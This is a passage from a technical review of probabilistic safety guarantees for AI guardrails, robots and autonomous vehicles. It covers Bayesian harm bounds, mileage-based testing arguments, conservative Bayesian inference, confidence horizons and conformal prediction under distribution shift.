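The first relies on convergence. If the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution, the theories on the list all differ, and the true one has a prior above zero, then the posterior almost surely concentrates on the truth, so after some time N the true theory is always the most probable. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm. From time N onwards, this theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's and its product is at least as high, so its predicted harm is at least the true chance of harm.

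The proof doesn't provide N, which varies between runs of data, and the guardrail cannot determine from the data whether it has passed N. How quickly the data favour the true theory depends on what the rival theories predict. If a ramp never causes falls, a theory that predicts a fall on one use in a million takes about 10,000 times as many uses to rule out as one that predicts a fall on 1% of uses.

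The second kind of bound holds from the start, and the data may depend on the past and on the agent's own actions. Let P₀ be the prior of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by its posterior is a supermartingale, which starts at 1/P₀. Ville's inequality then gives

P( the true theory's posterior ever falls below δP₀ ) ≤ δ

The guardrail can therefore ignore theories with a very small posterior and use the highest chance of harm predicted by the others. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those ranked above it. If α is less than δP₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm does not exceed the highest prediction among the kept theories at any time or for any action.

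| | Convergence bound | Bound at all times |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Independent, from one distribution | May depend on the past and on the agent |
| List of theories | Countable, all different | Countable |
| Prior of the true theory | Above zero | Above zero, and known to exceed α/δ |
| Holds from | An unknown time N | The first action |
| Chance that it fails | Zero after N | At most δ |

The second bound leads to the horizon claim that the chance of harm in n actions is at most δ + nC if the guardrail allows only actions with a predicted chance of harm of at most C. For a robot that takes 72 million actions a year, a yearly limit of one in a million could be split equally between δ and nC, with δ at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and C at about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵. The designers must also decide what the robot does when the guardrail blocks every action.

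The weak point is P₀, because to choose α the designers need a lower limit on the prior of a theory they can't identify. If the true theory is missing from the list, P₀ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Adding theories makes the list likelier to contain the truth but lowers the prior of each, so α must be smaller and the guardrail becomes more cautious. With P₀ = 1/1,000 and the δ above, α must be below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A theory that predicts a fall on 1% of uses of a harmless ramp, with the same prior as the truth, then stays on the committee until the guardrail has recorded about 2,100 safe uses. The robot can't supply this data because the guardrail blocks it from using the ramp. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour.

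The guardrails were tested on a simulated machine with ten levers, which explodes and kills the agent if it pays out more than a set amount. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average payout of each lever, so there are 1,024 theories, all with the same prior. Each run lasted up to 25 pulls, and results were averaged over 10,000 runs. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few levers and the agent often died. Deaths also depended on C, the risk allowed per pull. At C = 0.1, even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

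In this experiment, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024. The guardrail still overestimated the true risk much more often than the theorem required, but at large α it did so mainly for the less dangerous levers. For levers with a true 50% chance of an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk. An assessor who checked only how often the estimates were high enough overall would have missed this.

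Bengio and colleagues also point out that data cannot distinguish the theory "harm has occurred" from the theory "the sensor has recorded harm" while the sensor works. If the sensor fails, the data will support the second theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail is probably still using both theories when the sensor first fails. It can then block actions that would disable the sensor, if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

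### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards

A learning system can be unsafe because its final *policy* (the rule that selects an action in each state) is dangerous, or because it causes harm while learning a good one. Convergence theorems concern only the final policy. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) note in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that many safe-learning methods, such as those that build safety into the rewards, may give no guarantee in the early stages of learning.

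The paper's own method limits risk during training as well as after it. It computes in advance, for each state, the probability that the system will stay safe over a coming period. While the system learns, a filter changes its actions as little as necessary to keep that probability from falling below a chosen level. The filter needs to look only a moment ahead because the probability already accounts for long-term risk. Engineers need an equation for the system's motion and noise, and accurate measurements of its state. They must also choose the period carefully, because if the filter guarantees only a 99.9% chance of safety over the next ten seconds, the chance of a failure within an hour could be as high as 30%.

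A common solution is to train the system offline, in a simulator or on recorded data, and freeze the policy before deployment. Falls in a simulator harm nobody, so the robot can try every action there as often as Q-learning requires. The frozen policy no longer explores or changes, so engineers can look for a barrier function for it or count its failures in tests. If the building doesn't change either, a constant hazard rate becomes plausible.

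The convergence theorem gives no guarantee about the policy that the makers deploy, because they stopped training after a finite number of steps. They need evidence about that particular policy, and evidence from a simulator is only as good as the simulator's match with the building. Modelling errors add up over the steps of a horizon claim, so to keep the total error below one in a million over 72 million steps, the simulator's transition probabilities must be accurate to within 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step.

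Recorded data avoid simulation errors but cover only actions that someone took. If human operators always kept the robot two metres away from the stairs, the records contain nothing about the edge. The learning software may then extrapolate a high value for stepping forward at the edge, and it gets no experience before deployment that would correct the mistake.

Freezing the policy also preserves its mistakes. If the robot has a wrong belief about one corridor, it will act on that belief every time it passes, whereas it might have corrected the belief if it were still learning. Makers will want to correct such errors with updates, but each updated policy needs its own evidence.

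## How far ahead can past safe operation support a claim?

Once the makers freeze a policy, they can deploy the robot or vehicle and count its accidents. If each mile independently carries the same probability p of a death, the strong law of large numbers applies again, and the observed death rate converges almost surely to p. But any fleet's record is finite, so an assessor has to work out what it supports and for how much future driving.

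### Counting miles

In the United States in 2013, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet covers 20 million miles without a death, its estimated death rate is zero. A fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have an 80% chance of the same record, and a fleet ten times as dangerous would have an 11% chance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) reports that Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would have been weak evidence about the fleet's death rate.

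The probability of n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

which falls to 5% when n reaches ln(20)/p, or about 3/p. For p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ this comes to 275 million miles. The figure became well known through a study for the RAND Corporation by Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*. A hundred vehicles averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

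Testers call this result "95% confidence" that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. This is a statistical confidence level, not a degree of belief. It means that a fleet no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a record.

The required distance grows if the vehicles do kill people. If their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing with the same confidence that it is lower takes about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the vehicles go on sale.

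Claims about less serious crashes can be tested sooner because those crashes happen more often. If human drivers have a given type of injury crash once in a million miles, three million miles without one are enough to support a claim that the fleet has fewer. But the comparison is fair only if the fleet drives on similar roads and both sets of records count the same crashes. A low injury rate also doesn't guarantee a low death rate. Zhao and colleagues reject another shortcut, extrapolating from the falling number of times that human drivers have to take over.

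The aviation industry faced the same problem long before driverless cars. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test rig. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini recall that this requirement prompted them to ask, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, what any kind of evidence could establish about complex software. They considered testing, reliability trends, models of the software's structure and good engineering practice. Combining these raises the level of reliability an assessor can justify, but they judged the increase too small.

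Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion, also in 1993. They argued that the amount of testing needed is impractical whether testers treat software as a black box or model its internal structure, for example as several versions that check one another.

Testing can support more modest targets. If a system handles 4,602 test demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, according to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. Their example is the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 after a review found that a simpler hardware system could compensate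 for the weaker requirement. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

### What the assessor believed beforehand

The figure of 275 million miles doesn't account for what the makers knew before driving began. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, which here means a probability distribution over all possible death rates, and few assessors could justify one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only the parts of the prior that the assessor can defend, and gives the worst result over all priors consistent with them.

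Zhao and colleagues work through a case in which the assessor is 90% confident that a fleet is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case for a clean record, the fleet is either exactly 100 times as safe, with odds of 9 to 1, or only just worse than human drivers. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because the worse fleet is less likely to survive it. After n miles the odds have grown by a factor of

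exp( (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n )

and it takes 69 million miles to get from 9 to 19. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. So the prior can make the requirement either much lighter or much heavier than RAND's. And however long the clean record, it never supports a claim that the fleet is more than 100 times as safe, because the assessor's prior gives no reason to believe that.

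The conservative method requires far more miles when the record includes deaths. If there have been 43 deaths and the makers want to claim a rate 20% below that of human drivers, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 6.4 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion. The conservative figure depends heavily on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In the worst case, every fleet that meets the makers' goal has that minimum rate. Forty-three deaths would be almost impossible for such a fleet, so the record is strong evidence that the goal was not met. If the assessor instead sets the minimum at 10⁻¹², the requirement falls to about 45 billion miles.

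### Risk over a stated period

An assessor can calculate the risk over a future period without first estimating the death rate. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) do this by starting from the assessor's confidence that the system has no dangerous fault.

Suppose that this confidence is 90% and that the assessor can say nothing about the failure rate in the remaining 10% of cases. Strigini and Povyakalo prove, for a system that responds to separate demands, that the worst prior puts the whole 10% on a single value. The same reasoning works for a system that runs continuously and has a failure rate λ if it is faulty. A faulty system survives a period t with probability e^(−λt). It survives t but fails in the following period s with probability e^(−λt) − e^(−λ(t+s)). By Bayes' rule, the chance of a failure in the next s, after a clean record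 of length t, is

0.1 × ( e^(−λt) − e^(−λ(t+s)) ) / ( 0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt) )

A fault with a high λ would almost certainly have caused a failure already, while one with a low λ will rarely cause a failure during s. The worst value of λ lies in between and depends on how far ahead the assessor looks.

| Period ahead | Worst-case chance of a failure | Failure rate in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| t/10 | 0.4% | 0.99/t |
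| t | 2.6% | 0.72/t |
| 5t | 6.0% | 0.37/t |
| 100t | 9.5% | 0.05/t |
| For ever | 10% | Close to zero |

The chances in the table depend only on the ratio of s to t, so a record ten times as long supports the same claim about a period ten times as long. The last row stays at 10% however long the record is, because a fault could always be rare enough to have caused no failure so far and still cause one eventually. Operating without failure therefore lowers the risk over any fixed period, but the limit on the risk over all time depends only on what the assessor believed before seeing the record.

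When s is much shorter than t, the formula simplifies. The chance that a faulty system survives t and then fails in the next s is at most about s × λe^(−λt). This is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals s/(et), with e = 2.718. After a clean record, the worst-case risk is then at most

(1/9) × s/(et)

The target for the delivery robot was a less than one-in-a-million chance of a fall in the next year. If its makers were 90% confident at the start that it had no dangerous fault, they would need about 41,000 robot-years without a fall to meet that target. A fleet of 4,100 identical robots could accumulate these in ten years. Even then, the worst-case chance that at least one of those robots falls during the following ten years would be 2.6%.

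A less careful choice of prior can make the risk look tiny. Suppose that the system has survived 1,000 demands, and that the assessor treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely if there is a fault. Although this prior looks pessimistic, because it implies that a faulty system fails on half of all demands on average, the 1,000 demands would have revealed almost all of those faults. The calculated chance of a failure in the next 1,000 demands is therefore only 1 in 18,000, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

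The risk from a 1% doubt far exceeded the delivery robot's one-in-a-million target, and the same doubt also dominates the risk when the claim is much stronger. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a new system with a claimed failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per demand. If the assessor is 99% confident in that claim and certain only that the probability is at most 10⁻³, the worst-case chance of a failure on the next demand is about 10⁻⁵. Strengthening the claim to 10⁻¹² would barely change that figure.

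Strigini and Povyakalo suggest basing the 90% on the record of similar products from the same organisation, or on data about how many faults its checks usually catch. Both are open to challenge, because an old product may have contained faults that never caused a failure. Some past systems also had serious faults. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

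If the software causes even one failure, the probability that it is fault-free drops to zero and the argument no longer holds. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength. When a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it and look for the cause, however strong the earlier statistical evidence was.

### Growing a fleet

A company has to operate a system before it can have evidence from operation, so many companies start small. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use the worst-case calculation to decide how fast a fleet may grow.

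The company chooses how confident it must be that no accident will happen. That choice and its prior confidence that the vehicles have no dangerous fault determine a multiple k. After T vehicle-months without an accident, the fleet may run for another kT vehicle-months before the worst-case risk exceeds the limit. Bishop and colleagues call this the *confidence horizon*. The last three columns of the table show the prior confidence that each multiple requires.

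| Future operation ÷ past operation (k) | Future time ÷ past time, fleet growing steadily | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 9.05 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

To make a claim about a future period 100 times as long as its record of safe operation, the company needs to be about as confident before seeing the record as it wants to be afterwards, so the record adds almost nothing. If the future period is only a fifth as long as the record, a prior confidence of 50% is enough to justify 95% confidence afterwards.

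The second column is lower than the first because a growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If new vehicles join at a constant rate, the total operation after time t is proportional to t². Past and future operation together may reach (k + 1) times the past amount, and the fleet gets there when the total time has grown by a factor of √(k + 1). The horizon in calendar time is therefore

( √(k + 1) − 1 ) × t

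which is 1.45t for k = 5. After one year of steady growth, the company can look ahead about a year and a half. With a fleet of constant size, it could look ahead five years.

One of their examples is a vehicle for a controlled site, such as a mine or a factory. Five vehicles run for 24 months, which gives 120 vehicle-months. With k = 5, this supports another 600 vehicle-months, a horizon of ten years for the same five vehicles. But if the factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet will use up the 600 vehicle-months in about ten months. If the company instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

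Cars for public roads are a harder case, because nobody can credibly claim that their software has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues instead use the claim that the accident rate is very low. Suppose that the makers are 80% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and want 90% confidence that no accident will happen during testing. This gives k = 3. They can run one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After these 13 vehicle-months without an accident, they can run the nine cars for another 39 vehicle-months, which takes 4.3 months. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, treating the rate as zero is reasonable for the first 100 vehicle-months, because a rate of 10⁻⁸ adds only a 1% chance of an accident over that period.

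A company that renews its horizon at every stage accepts a risk of up to 10% each time. The total risk is limited because these risks all come from the same initial doubt. If the low accident rate is negligible over the whole test, the chance of an accident at one or more stages cannot exceed 20%.

The method stops working for a large fleet on public roads, even if the fleet is safe. A fleet exactly as safe as the average American driver has an even chance of causing a death within 64 million miles, and the first such accident would eliminate the confidence the company had calculated. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early testing, where an accident would be a strong warning that the vehicles are less safe than their makers thought. For the long period after that, when there have been a few accidents but not enough to estimate a rate, they call for further research. The method also requires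 future journeys to resemble past ones. An accident-free summer is therefore poor evidence about safety in winter, and after a software update, past journeys may no longer be evidence about future ones at all.

### Removing faults one at a time

After an accident, engineers usually try to find the fault and remove it. In 1996 Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield derived a limit on the failure rate that remains. Suppose that the software starts with N faults, that fault i causes failures at a rate λᵢ, and that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. The chance that fault i is still present after time T is e^(−λᵢT), so on average it contributes

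λᵢ × e^(−λᵢT)

to the failure rate at that time. As in the earlier calculation, this is largest when λᵢ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). Adding up all N faults gives

expected failure rate after time T ≤ N/(eT)

If the software starts with 100 faults, its expected failure rate after ten million hours is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however often each fault causes a failure. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 370 million hours, or about ten years for 10,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day. Up to 100 failures may happen in that time.

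The worst-case Bayesian calculation is closely related. A 10% chance of a single fault corresponds to an expected N of 0.1. The chance that a given fault survives until T and then causes a failure before 2T is at most 1/4, so the chance of a failure in that second period is at most 2.5%. The Bayesian figure of 2.6% is slightly higher because it is conditional on there being no failures in the first period. The expected number of failures over all future time is at most N.

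The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The engineers know the initial number of faults, or at least an upper limit on its expected value.
- Each fault causes failures at a constant rate, which requires the pattern of use to stay the same.
- Somebody notices every failure and traces it to the right fault.
- Each repair removes the fault completely and introduces no new one.

The last assumption matters most, because if every repair replaced one fault with another that caused failures just as often, the failure rate would never fall. Engineers can often correct a faulty line in a conventional program and leave the rest unchanged, but retraining a neural network to recognise one kind of pedestrian may change how it responds to others. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to systems with learned components might make the failure probability move up and down without clearly declining.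 What would count as one fault in a neural network is also unclear, so N may have no defensible value.

### Checking the record every day

The 95% confidence in the RAND calculation applies to a test whose length the testers fixed in advance. But a fleet operator looks at the record every day and may be tempted to extend an unsuccessful test.

Suppose the tester plans for 275 million miles without a death. If someone dies during the test, she extends it to 435 million miles and passes the fleet if there has been only one death by then. After a second death, she extends it to 578 million miles and allows two. Each test alone has a 5% chance of passing a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, but using them in sequence raises that chance to 9.4%. If she is willing to keep extending the test indefinitely, such a fleet will almost surely pass.

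A *confidence sequence* prevents this. It gives a new upper limit on the accident rate at every moment, and with probability at least 95% all of these limits are correct at once, so the tester can stop whenever she likes.

A simple one needs only a few lines. Let λ be the true rate and N the number of accidents by time t, and follow the quantity

e^(λt/2) / 2ᴺ

It starts at 1, grows steadily at a rate of λ/2, and halves at every accident. Because accidents occur at a rate of λ, the growth and the halving cancel out on average, so the quantity is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Rearranging this shows that, with probability at least 95%, at every moment

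λ < ( 2 ln 20 + 2N ln 2 ) / t ≈ ( 6.0 + 1.4N ) / t

The freedom to stop at any time requires more driving. Without a death, the tester now needs 550 million miles to show that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, twice as many as before, and each death adds 127 million. In the long run this simple limit settles at 39% above the true rate, so except by luck it could never show that a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers is safer at all. More elaborate versions average over many such quantities, with different factors in place of the halving, and their limits converge to the true rate.

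A confidence sequence solves only the problem of repeated looking. Its limits still assume a constant rate, and they bound that rate rather than the chance of a death over the future period the assessor cares about. Suppose the upper limit has fallen to the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. The assessor can then claim that the chance of a death is at most about 1.1% over the next million miles and 66% over the next 100 million.

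### Which kind of failure?

All these calculations treat failures as identical, but a safety monitor can fail either by braking when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by missing a real danger. Some operating records list the monitor's failures without their type. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) ask whether conservative Bayesian inference remains conservative when this information is missing.

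The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. The missing detail has no effect as long as the monitor makes no mistakes. After a mistake, the assessor's confidence drops, and the assessor needs to know how many further correct decisions would restore it.

If the assessor ignores the type of failure, the worst-case confidence that the monitor is good can be modest but above zero. If the record shows that the mistake was a missed danger, that confidence falls to zero, and no number of correct decisions can restore it. This happens because the assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that all good monitors make only false alarms, in which case a single missed danger proves that this monitor is not a good one.

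The assessor can rule out this extreme case by arguing that every monitor has at least a tiny probability of each kind of mistake, which Salako and Muhammad set at 10⁻¹⁵. Confidence can then recover, but slowly. After a first run of about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and one mistake, the assessor needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions, roughly 1,000 times the number that a calculation ignoring the kind of mistake would give.

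The vaguer record therefore gives the more optimistic answer, even though both calculations report a worst case. Each finds the worst prior for the data it uses, and the first uses less of the available information. A worst-case result can still be too optimistic if the calculation leaves out a fact that would have made the result worse.

Salako and Muhammad also give a remedy for records that lack this detail. If there are two failures of unknown type, for example, the assessor repeats the calculation for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, then reports the lowest confidence. This result is conservative but may be useless, because the lowest confidence is zero if the assessor can't set a separate lower bound on the rate of each kind of mistake.

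Better records would help, but they are hard to make. The operator can usually tell afterwards whether a monitor was right to let a vehicle carry on. But if the monitor brakes, a safe stop does not show that the danger was real, because nobody sees what would have happened without braking. To count false alarms, the operator has to simulate those events, including how other drivers would have reacted, so the count is only as reliable as the simulation.

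## What happens to a bound when its assumptions fail?

A clean safety record is evidence about next year only if next year's vehicles and roads resemble last year's. Convergence theorems and finite-time bounds also assume that something stays fixed, such as a distribution, a program or an environment. In practice, engineers may choose a distribution that gives rare events the wrong probabilities, companies update their software, and the environment changes.

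### Rare behaviour on the road

A common way for an autonomous vehicle to avoid other cars is to draw a tube around each car's predicted path, wide enough that the car stays inside except with probability δ, and plan a route outside the tubes. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, found that almost all published methods used a δ of 0.001 or more. If every ten-second plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a safety violation, one happens about every three hours. They estimate that the equivalent figure for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷ and argue that autonomous vehicles need 10⁻⁸. Even 10⁻⁸ would allow 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ violations per hour, which is 36 times the European Union's indicative figure for deaths, although not every violation would kill someone.

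The experimenters tested several models of human drivers on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, under conditions that favoured the models. Each model received the first two seconds of a ten-second stretch and predicted the rest. The training data included close matches for every test situation, and the experimenters gave the model the lane the driver was heading for. They counted errors only within a two-second window, because a real planner would soon have a new prediction.

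The normal distribution was roughly right for δ of 0.01 or more and highly inaccurate below that. Combining up to four normal distributions did not help. The tube for a δ of about 10⁻⁷ was also wide enough to extend into the neighbouring lanes, which would make it hard for anyone to drive alongside. More data cannot correct a distribution of the wrong shape. In a test on artificial data, a single fitted normal distribution underestimated rare events about tenfold, and a larger training set made no difference.

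Engineers can avoid assuming a shape by drawing the tube directly from the recorded paths, but then the data must contain the rare events. Cheng and colleagues found that the amount of data required grew in proportion to 1/δ. If this trend continues to δ = 10⁻⁸, engineers would need trillions of kilometres of driving data, while all the cars and trucks in the United States covered about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The estimate extrapolates a long way from one dataset, but it agrees with a theoretical lower bound for methods that must work for any distribution.

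*Conformal prediction* seems to require much less. It measures how far drivers strayed from their predicted paths in n past cases and sets the width of the tube at a high quantile of those errors. If the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, the chance of leaving the tube is at most δ once n is about 1/δ. For δ = 10⁻⁸, n is about 100 million ten-second stretches, or 28 million kilometres at 100 km/h. But the guarantee is an average over all situations. If all the failures occur at one kind of junction making up 1% of driving, the risk there is 100 times the stated δ. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal region can cover most outcomes and still miss a separate, rarely visited area, which for a car might be the next lane.

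Redundancy does not solve the problem either, because two predictions of the same driver will probably both miss the same swerve, whereas two sensors may fail independently. Cheng and colleagues propose relying on rules that drivers follow, such as never pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. The bound then depends on how often drivers break the rule. If a vehicle meets ten drivers an hour while merging and one in ten million breaks the rule, it faces such a driver on average once in a million hours.

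### After an update

The standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under a strict reading, each software update resets the record to zero. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day collects 3 million hours a month. Showing with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours without a death. If the company updates the software every month, it never collects more than a tenth of the hours it needs.

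Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that a system's old record is still relevant after a small change, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. They use conservative Bayesian inference to combine the record of version A with a claim that version B is no worse. The assessor's confidence in that claim, φ, depends on the evidence for it. If the engineers only fixed known faults, the assessor's doubt should reflect how often similar fixes have made things worse. If they added an independent monitor that can stop the vehicle, B should fail only in situations where A would also have failed, so φ can be very high.

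Suppose the record makes the assessor 99% confident that A meets the target, and she is 95% confident that B is no worse than A. She can then be at least 94% confident that B meets the target, but only if the 95% takes A's record into account. Suppose instead that she formed it earlier, when she thought A had an even chance of meeting the target. Her 5% doubt may lie entirely in the cases where A meets the target, since a bad A is easy to match. The chance that B is worse in those cases would then be 10%, or 50% if she had given A only a 10% chance of meeting the target. A strong record for A may therefore mean that A turned out unusually well. Salako and colleagues show that formal versions of "no worse than before" that look alike can support quite different claims about B.

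If each of 12 monthly updates has a 1% chance of making the system less safe, the chance that at least one did may be as high as 12%. Driving with the newest version can reduce this doubt, but only as fast as the miles accumulate.

Updating a robot can also change how nearby people and machines behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) simulates both a car that meets pedestrians and a group of drones whose neighbours react to them. Tubes calibrated once, before the updates, lost their 90% coverage as the robot's behaviour changed. A method that accounted for the others' reactions at each update maintained that coverage.

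### Feedback instead of a fixed distribution

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, guarantee a long-run error frequency without assuming any fixed distribution. Their predictor gives a range of outcomes at each step and has a setting αₜ, the frequency of misses it currently aims for on past data. After each step the setting changes:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ( α − errₜ )

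Here α is the target frequency, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the value they used, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises the setting by 0.0005, which narrows the next range.

If the setting falls below 0, the range includes every possible outcome, so the next step can't be a miss. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and the next step must be a miss. The setting therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. But the total change in the setting after T steps is γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses, so the number of misses can't stray far from αT:

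| misses/T − α | ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / γT

This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, however the surroundings change. As T grows, the frequency of misses converges to α with probability one, so the same proof gives both a limit guarantee and a finite-time bound.

If the setting starts at 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so the average is within one percentage point of the target after 18,100 steps, or half an hour at ten steps a second. If the target is a safety-critical 10⁻⁸ and the setting starts there, the right-hand side is about 201/T. Guaranteeing that the average is within 10⁻⁸ of that target then takes 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 64 years at the same rate.

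For an assessor who worries only about too many misses, the wait falls to 116 days, because the lower limit on the setting allows only about one miss more than the target. But after a single miss, the setting also stays below 0 for about 116 days. During that time the predicted range includes everything, so the robot would have to treat every move as possibly unsafe.

### An average can hide a bad minute

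The bound does not restrict when the misses occur. Suppose a robot spends three minutes in an empty corridor and records 1,800 hits in a row. By then, the setting has risen from 0.1 to 1 and the ranges have shrunk to almost nothing. If the robot then enters a crowded hall, it can miss about 220 times in a row, over 22 seconds, before the ranges are wide enough again. Its average miss rate over the whole trip is still only about 11%.

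An algorithm can even achieve the correct long-run average without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts the widest range for 90% of the steps and the narrowest for the remaining 10%. Over 2,000 hours, that could mean 200 continuous hours of misses. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) concludes more generally that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable predictions at any individual time.

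Gibbs and Candès got less extreme results when they predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Over moving windows of 500 trading days, their method's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would have if its errors were independent and random. A version with a fixed setting failed clearly on some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae's during the 2008 financial crisis. But at the target rate, a 500-day window can contain 50 misses, and these could all fall in the same ten weeks without changing the window's average.

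Enforcing the average can make individual predictions less reliable. In unchanging surroundings, a perfect predictor with a 10% chance of a miss at each step would have a standard deviation of √(0.09T) in its number of misses over T steps. This exceeds 181 after about 364,000 steps, or ten hours. Adaptive conformal inference always keeps the number closer than that to its expected value, so it has to correct for chance. After a run of unusually few misses, it narrows its ranges until more occur.

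Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks faster than 1/√T. If the gap shrinks like 1/T, as it does here, the typical error in the chance of a miss at each step never fades, even when the surroundings don't change. If the gap shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can keep the long-run guarantee and still match ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when nothing changes. They construct such a method, which overrides ordinary conformal prediction only when the average is about to go out of bounds. Their result also covers unequal limits, so designers can avoid the loss by limiting excess misses tightly and excess hits loosely.

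Other variants adjust the step size. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves a similar finite-time bound for steps that shrink. Smaller steps make the predictions more stable, but the predictor reacts slowly to late changes in the surroundings. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) tunes the step size as it runs, and its guarantee applies to every time window of a chosen length, which makes long clusters of errors harder to hide.

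Two robot controllers use adaptive conformal inference to decide when to hand over to a safer backup. The filter in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) guarantees an average error rate of at most the target α plus a term that shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The filter does not certify that the backup is safe or rule out unsafe actions at individual moments. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the extra term explicitly. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, the term is 181/T, which adds 18 percentage points to the permitted error rate in a run of 1,000 steps. This guarantee also requires each new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, so it may not hold in new surroundings.

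### Watching the assumptions

Engineers can monitor whether an assumption still holds instead of removing it. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues describe how this might work for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. A proof shows that the vehicle will not lose the pipeline or hit an obstacle if it responds to commands as modelled and its sonar software makes only limited errors. A strong current or murky water could break these assumptions.

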